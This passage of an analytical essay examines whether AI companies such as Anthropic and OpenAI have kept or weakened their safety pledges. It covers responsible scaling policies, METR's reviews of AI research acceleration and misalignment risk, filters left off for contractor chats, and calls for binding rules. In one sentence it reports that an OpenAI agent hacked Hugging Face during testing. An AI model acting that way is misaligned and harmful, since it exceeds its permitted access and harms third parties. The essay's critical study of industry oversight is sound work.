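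The 2025 policy had a similar threshold that called for safeguards beyond the existing ones, and Anthropic still promised then not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. If that promise were still in place, the company would probably have to show that it had those safeguards or stop. Under version 3.4, crossing the threshold can trigger an outside review and certain promises about rivals, and the company plans to improve security and monitoring. Anthropic says its released models have not crossed the threshold, so it is unclear how soon even the review will become mandatory.

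The promises about rivals depend on how the competition stands:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a capable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as its lead lasts |
| It has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed the rivals' precautions, delaying if necessary |
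| Some rival is close behind and careless, or the evidence is unclear | No promise to delay, though it "would strongly consider" a pause |

The policy leaves open the third situation, which is probably the usual one. Krishan (2026) reports in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that Sabina Nong, who led the evidence-gathering for the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, said Anthropic would now only consider a pause if its competitors did the same. Her description is slightly too harsh, since the company also promises to delay when it is clearly ahead.

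Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reports. But Anthropic concedes in the policy that no developer has yet been in the position of pausing alone while careless rivals moved ahead, so the company was acting on a forecast about its rivals.

Critics disagree about whether the change was a mistake. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic abandoned earlier commitments, including one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. GovAI, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, argues that admitting limits is better than retaining promises the company won't keep, but worries that others will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The main disagreement is about whether a pause by Anthropic would lower the total risk. It would if rivals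 slowed down too or were just as careful, but might not if a careless rival took the lead.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI had tied its own policy to rivals' conduct ten months earlier, when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Citing the changing landscape, it wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

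*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the revision, points out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to a model that reached the company's highest danger level. Critics quoted by Fortune (2025) objected to the clause about rivals and to OpenAI making its disinformation tests voluntary.

The clause fits the prediction about rivals, but its conditions make it harder to abuse than an unconditional exemption. If OpenAI follows these conditions, outsiders will at least know when it has lowered its requirements.

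According to Nong, Google DeepMind and Meta had also pledged to pause unilaterally and then "voided those commitments entirely". Krishan does not report their reasons. Including Anthropic and OpenAI, four leading companies have weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause. The companies watch one another closely, so if one company's change gave the others an excuse, as GovAI feared, the four cases are closer to one confirmation than to four.

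### The dispute over a factor of two

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It expressed less certainty in a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company's central estimate there was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a factor above two plausible.

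The evaluator METR read this version and calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In Anthropic's example, that would turn a ninefold yearly gain into a 76-fold one, while the threshold factor of two would make it 81-fold. METR thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company had understated the acceleration and had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold by July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low.

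METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Benchmark scores alone gave a factor of about 1.9, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable assumptions. METR attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI, an estimate it called subjective.

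With so much uncertainty, Anthropic's "not yet" was defensible as a best guess, but the company should have told readers that the threshold was within the margin of error. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

The episode is mixed evidence on whether companies avoid estimates that outsiders can score. METR could fault Anthropic only because the company had set a numerical threshold and compared itself with it. Anthropic then gave METR internal data for eleven weeks and let it publish a conclusion less flattering than Anthropic's own. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of an earlier review, which covered the report's section on misalignment (models pursuing goals their developer did not intend). *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section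 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic made no redactions and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about acceleration, saying it could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Outsiders have to take METR's word for much of it. If Anthropic mainly feared being proved wrong, we would expect it to suppress METR's verdict too, so commercial secrecy is the better explanation.

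Anthropic's overall risk ratings are harder to score, because nobody can check a rating against later events without knowing what probability it stands for. In August, for example, the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

The roadmap comes closer to a scored forecast. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal that by January 1, 2027, it would be at least as good at finding ways around its biological weapons filters as all the outsiders in its reward program combined. It stated "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that Anthropic met the goal on October 6, almost three months early. This counts against the prediction, though the company graded itself. Readers also can't score "moderate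 confidence" without knowing whether it means 50% or 80%.

### Contractor chats without filters

When Anthropic listed its biological weapons filters among the policy's successes in February 2026, the filters were not running on a large group of contractor conversations. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap lasted from May 2025, when the company first deployed models with the filters, until April 2026. An outsider who knew only that Anthropic had activated the filters could not have noticed the gap.

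This matches the decoupling prediction, but nothing shows that Anthropic wanted only the appearance of safety. It may have overlooked the contractors. Its 2024 policy also allowed access controls and monitoring instead of some safeguards for sufficiently trusted users, so the gap may not have violated the policy.

The public knows about the gap because Anthropic disclosed it. The company's current policy requires each Risk Report to cover notable departures from the practices it had described. Decoupling theory would predict that an organization avoids such inspection. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was initially skeptical of the reports but changed his mind because the company revealed alarming information it did not have to disclose. The 2026 rewrite therefore made Anthropic's conduct easier to inspect, although it weakened the company's commitments. A rival that discloses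 no such failures may have looked less carefully.

Outside reviewers can now look beyond procedure, and Anthropic asks them to judge the strength of its reasoning and say where they disagree. But Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the company's own report, so they could not check whether it was accurate. METR saw much more for its November assessment, though it neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

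New laws have given the companies another reason to keep two sets of documents. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet legal requirements. It kept its Preparedness Framework to describe its fuller approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. Separate documents may be clearer for regulators, but they could also limit what California can enforce if the state treats only the compliance document as the framework a company must follow.

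### Studies and incidents

METR had also reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, in which the company argued that the risk from AI automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and counted one missing answer as a no. It had also overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR recommended better surveys and indicators that give earlier warning.

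By August, Anthropic's private report included a leading indicator of the kind METR had asked for. Good criticism seems to have improved a document the company was already producing, just as cities often adopted better wording for letters they already sent. Studies that changed a company's schedule are harder to find. In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm, disclosed that Claude was writing over 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. It argued that the world should keep open the option of slowing or pausing development (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*). Two months later, according to Axios, Anthropic was not slowing development broadly.

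Incidents have had a more visible effect. Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its misalignment rating. OpenAI announced on August 18 that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. The month before, one of its agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing, as X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports.

The evidence may also be too weak to justify a costly decision, which would make the companies' caution reasonable. Anthropic had expected its thresholds to produce agreement about when models became dangerous. But its models passed most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, so it could not make a strong case that they were safe, and the results were not enough to make a strong case that they were dangerous. It supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models exist by the time such studies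 finish. Nobody yet knows how companies would respond to clear evidence that arrived on time.

### Companies that held back

Several companies have accepted a cost for safety without waiting for their rivals, and these cases deserve as much weight as the weakened pledges.

The Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot gave up performance that its competitors could advertise. Because it planned to publish the model's weights, it also could not rely on filters, which anyone running their own copy can remove.

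The sacrifice was modest, however. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement and still released a model far better at hacking than the last one. Filtering data is also an ordinary part of preparing a model, so it is the kind of practice that should spread early. The case is evidence against the claim that companies never accept a competitive disadvantage unilaterally, but it does not show that a company would give up a release.

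In April 2026, Anthropic delayed the general release of Mythos Preview because it judged the model too good at hacking, and gave it only to selected organizations so that they could secure their software. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI (2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. On June 9, Anthropic released for general use Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

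Waiting is easier for a company that is ahead, and Anthropic's policy also commits it to more in that situation. The restriction is therefore consistent with the prediction that commitments loosen as rivals catch up, but it is just as consistent with the company having waited until its safeguards were ready. According to The Decoder, the security company Palo Alto Networks first expected attackers to get comparable tools within six months, and later thought it would happen sooner. If attackers were about to get such tools anyway, each further month of restriction would have protected less.

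OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 is the clearest counterexample. On August 7 it announced that it had paused parts of its Astra model's development after the model crossed OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity in internal tests (X-Risk Daily, *X-Risk Weekly*, 2026). OpenAI had promised to halt development in that situation until it had adequate safeguards, so a written stop condition appears to have changed what it did. Later that month it slowed development more generally and delayed a release for a safety review, even though Anthropic was not slowing broadly.

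The pause covered only parts of the work, and Astra was on the market by November. The general slowdown also followed an embarrassing break-in at another company, which might have led to lawsuits or new rules. Even so, these weeks are evidence against the claim that no leading company will slow down by itself.

In the fourth case, Krishan reports that in February 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its models and lost the contract. That same month, it withdrew its general promise to hold back unsafe models. Anthropic may have kept one commitment and dropped the other because losing a contract costs a company some revenue, while pausing development could make it lose its place among the leaders. The commitment it kept was also narrow. Like OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, Anthropic had once banned military uses and then accepted defense work, and it still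 ruled out only fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

### Calls for binding rules

If companies believe they would lose too much by acting alone, they may ask for rules that bind everyone. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research.

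In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, with support from the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and from Elon Musk. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed a law for leading developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

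An example shows why a company might want a rule that it won't adopt alone. Suppose two companies can each skip a slow safety step. If only one skips it, that company takes business worth 10 from the other. Each company that skips the step adds a 1% chance of a catastrophe that would cost each company 500, an expected loss of 5 each. The table gives one company's average gain.

| | Rival takes the step | Rival skips it |
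|---|---|---|
| Company takes the step | 0 | −15 |
| Company skips it | 5 | −10 |

Each company does better by skipping the step, whatever its rival does, but both are better off if both take it than if neither does. They would therefore benefit from a rule that bound them both. AI companies would share in the harm from a disaster, which gives them a reason to want reform that the cities competing for a railway grant lacked, because the government bore the loss in that case.

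The example also shows when a company would benefit from holding back even without a rule. If the catastrophe would cost each company 1,500, skipping the step adds an expected loss of 15 and wins business worth 10, so a company should take the step even if its rival doesn't. A chief executive who fears a catastrophe enough should therefore be willing to hold back alone. Anthropic would reply that holding back might not reduce the risk, since a less careful developer could take its place. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, still in force in December, does not include the wait that Amodei wants the law to impose.

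Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry obtains rules that serve its own interests. The charge is plausible because large companies can pay for evaluators and paperwork more easily than newcomers can. A company that asks for rules while it keeps racing also gains a reputation for caution and gives up little. The reviewers for the 2026 safety index had already dismissed the companies' earlier calls for a coordinated pause as rhetoric, because nobody was willing to go first and there was no defined trigger or anyone to decide when it applied.

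Amodei's plan answers part of that criticism, because it gives the government the power to decide and ties the wait to a specific event. The wait would also hold back the leading company most, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to protect the leaders, unless other parts of the law held back the followers more. In its policy, Anthropic recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary paperwork. The final wording of a law would be better evidence about capture than guesses about motives. It would show whether small developers are exempt, who chooses the evaluators, and whether the leading companies accept duties that burden them more than their rivals.

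The employees' letter is stronger evidence for the collective-action explanation than Amodei's plan is, because staff gain less from shaping a law than he does. But they still have an interest in their employers' success, and they asked the government to act while committing to nothing themselves.

### How AI companies differ from the earlier cases

Railway promoters could expect to be gone by the time costs overran, and taxpayers paid for the overruns. An AI catastrophe could harm the people who caused it, so they have better incentives than the promoters had. But a company still bears only a small part of the harm it might do, and it may give even that part too little weight if its leaders are optimistic about their precautions.

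AI companies' staff also differ from the cutters in Pakistan, who opposed the new die because it slowed them down. Many AI researchers want stricter precautions than their employers have adopted, and they can resign or report violations. Anthropic promises not to use contracts to stop employees from raising safety concerns, and it shares its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 of them. These conditions should narrow the gap between what companies write and what they do, though the effect weakens as fewer employees see the full reports.

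Only a few companies build the most capable models, so an agreement among them should be easier to reach and monitor than one among hundreds of local authorities. But a single company that stays out can undermine the agreement, and a developer in another country may not be subject to any law the others accept. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Krishan that people at the companies feel trapped in the race and that only binding standards for everyone can work.

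The earlier sections mostly concerned methods with a record of success, such as fixed scoring rules. Many AI safety practices have no such record, so a company that declines one may be making a reasonable judgment. Nobody knows how to secure a model against the best state hackers, for example. The excuse is weaker for practices that need no new science, such as running existing filters on every conversation or telling readers when a test result's margin of error includes the threshold.

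AI is changing so fast that it is hard to tell whether a company revised a policy honestly or loosened it for convenience. A company that never changed a policy written in 2023, when its models were essentially chatbots, would be following outdated rules. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July, partly to clarify the second time that a steady overall pace kept up only by AI would not count as meeting it. That made the threshold harder to reach, yet the company declared it met four months later. A company determined to avoid the threshold could have waited or redefined it again, although by then reaching it no longer required a halt.

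Speed also means that better tests of the predictions will come soon, based on facts that nobody knew when making them. On its own schedule, Anthropic should publish its next Risk Report by mid-February 2027. The predictions about scorable estimates and competition will have failed if the company states the probability that it has crossed each threshold, lets reviewers publish most of their evidence, or adopts the 60 to 90 day wait before its rivals do.
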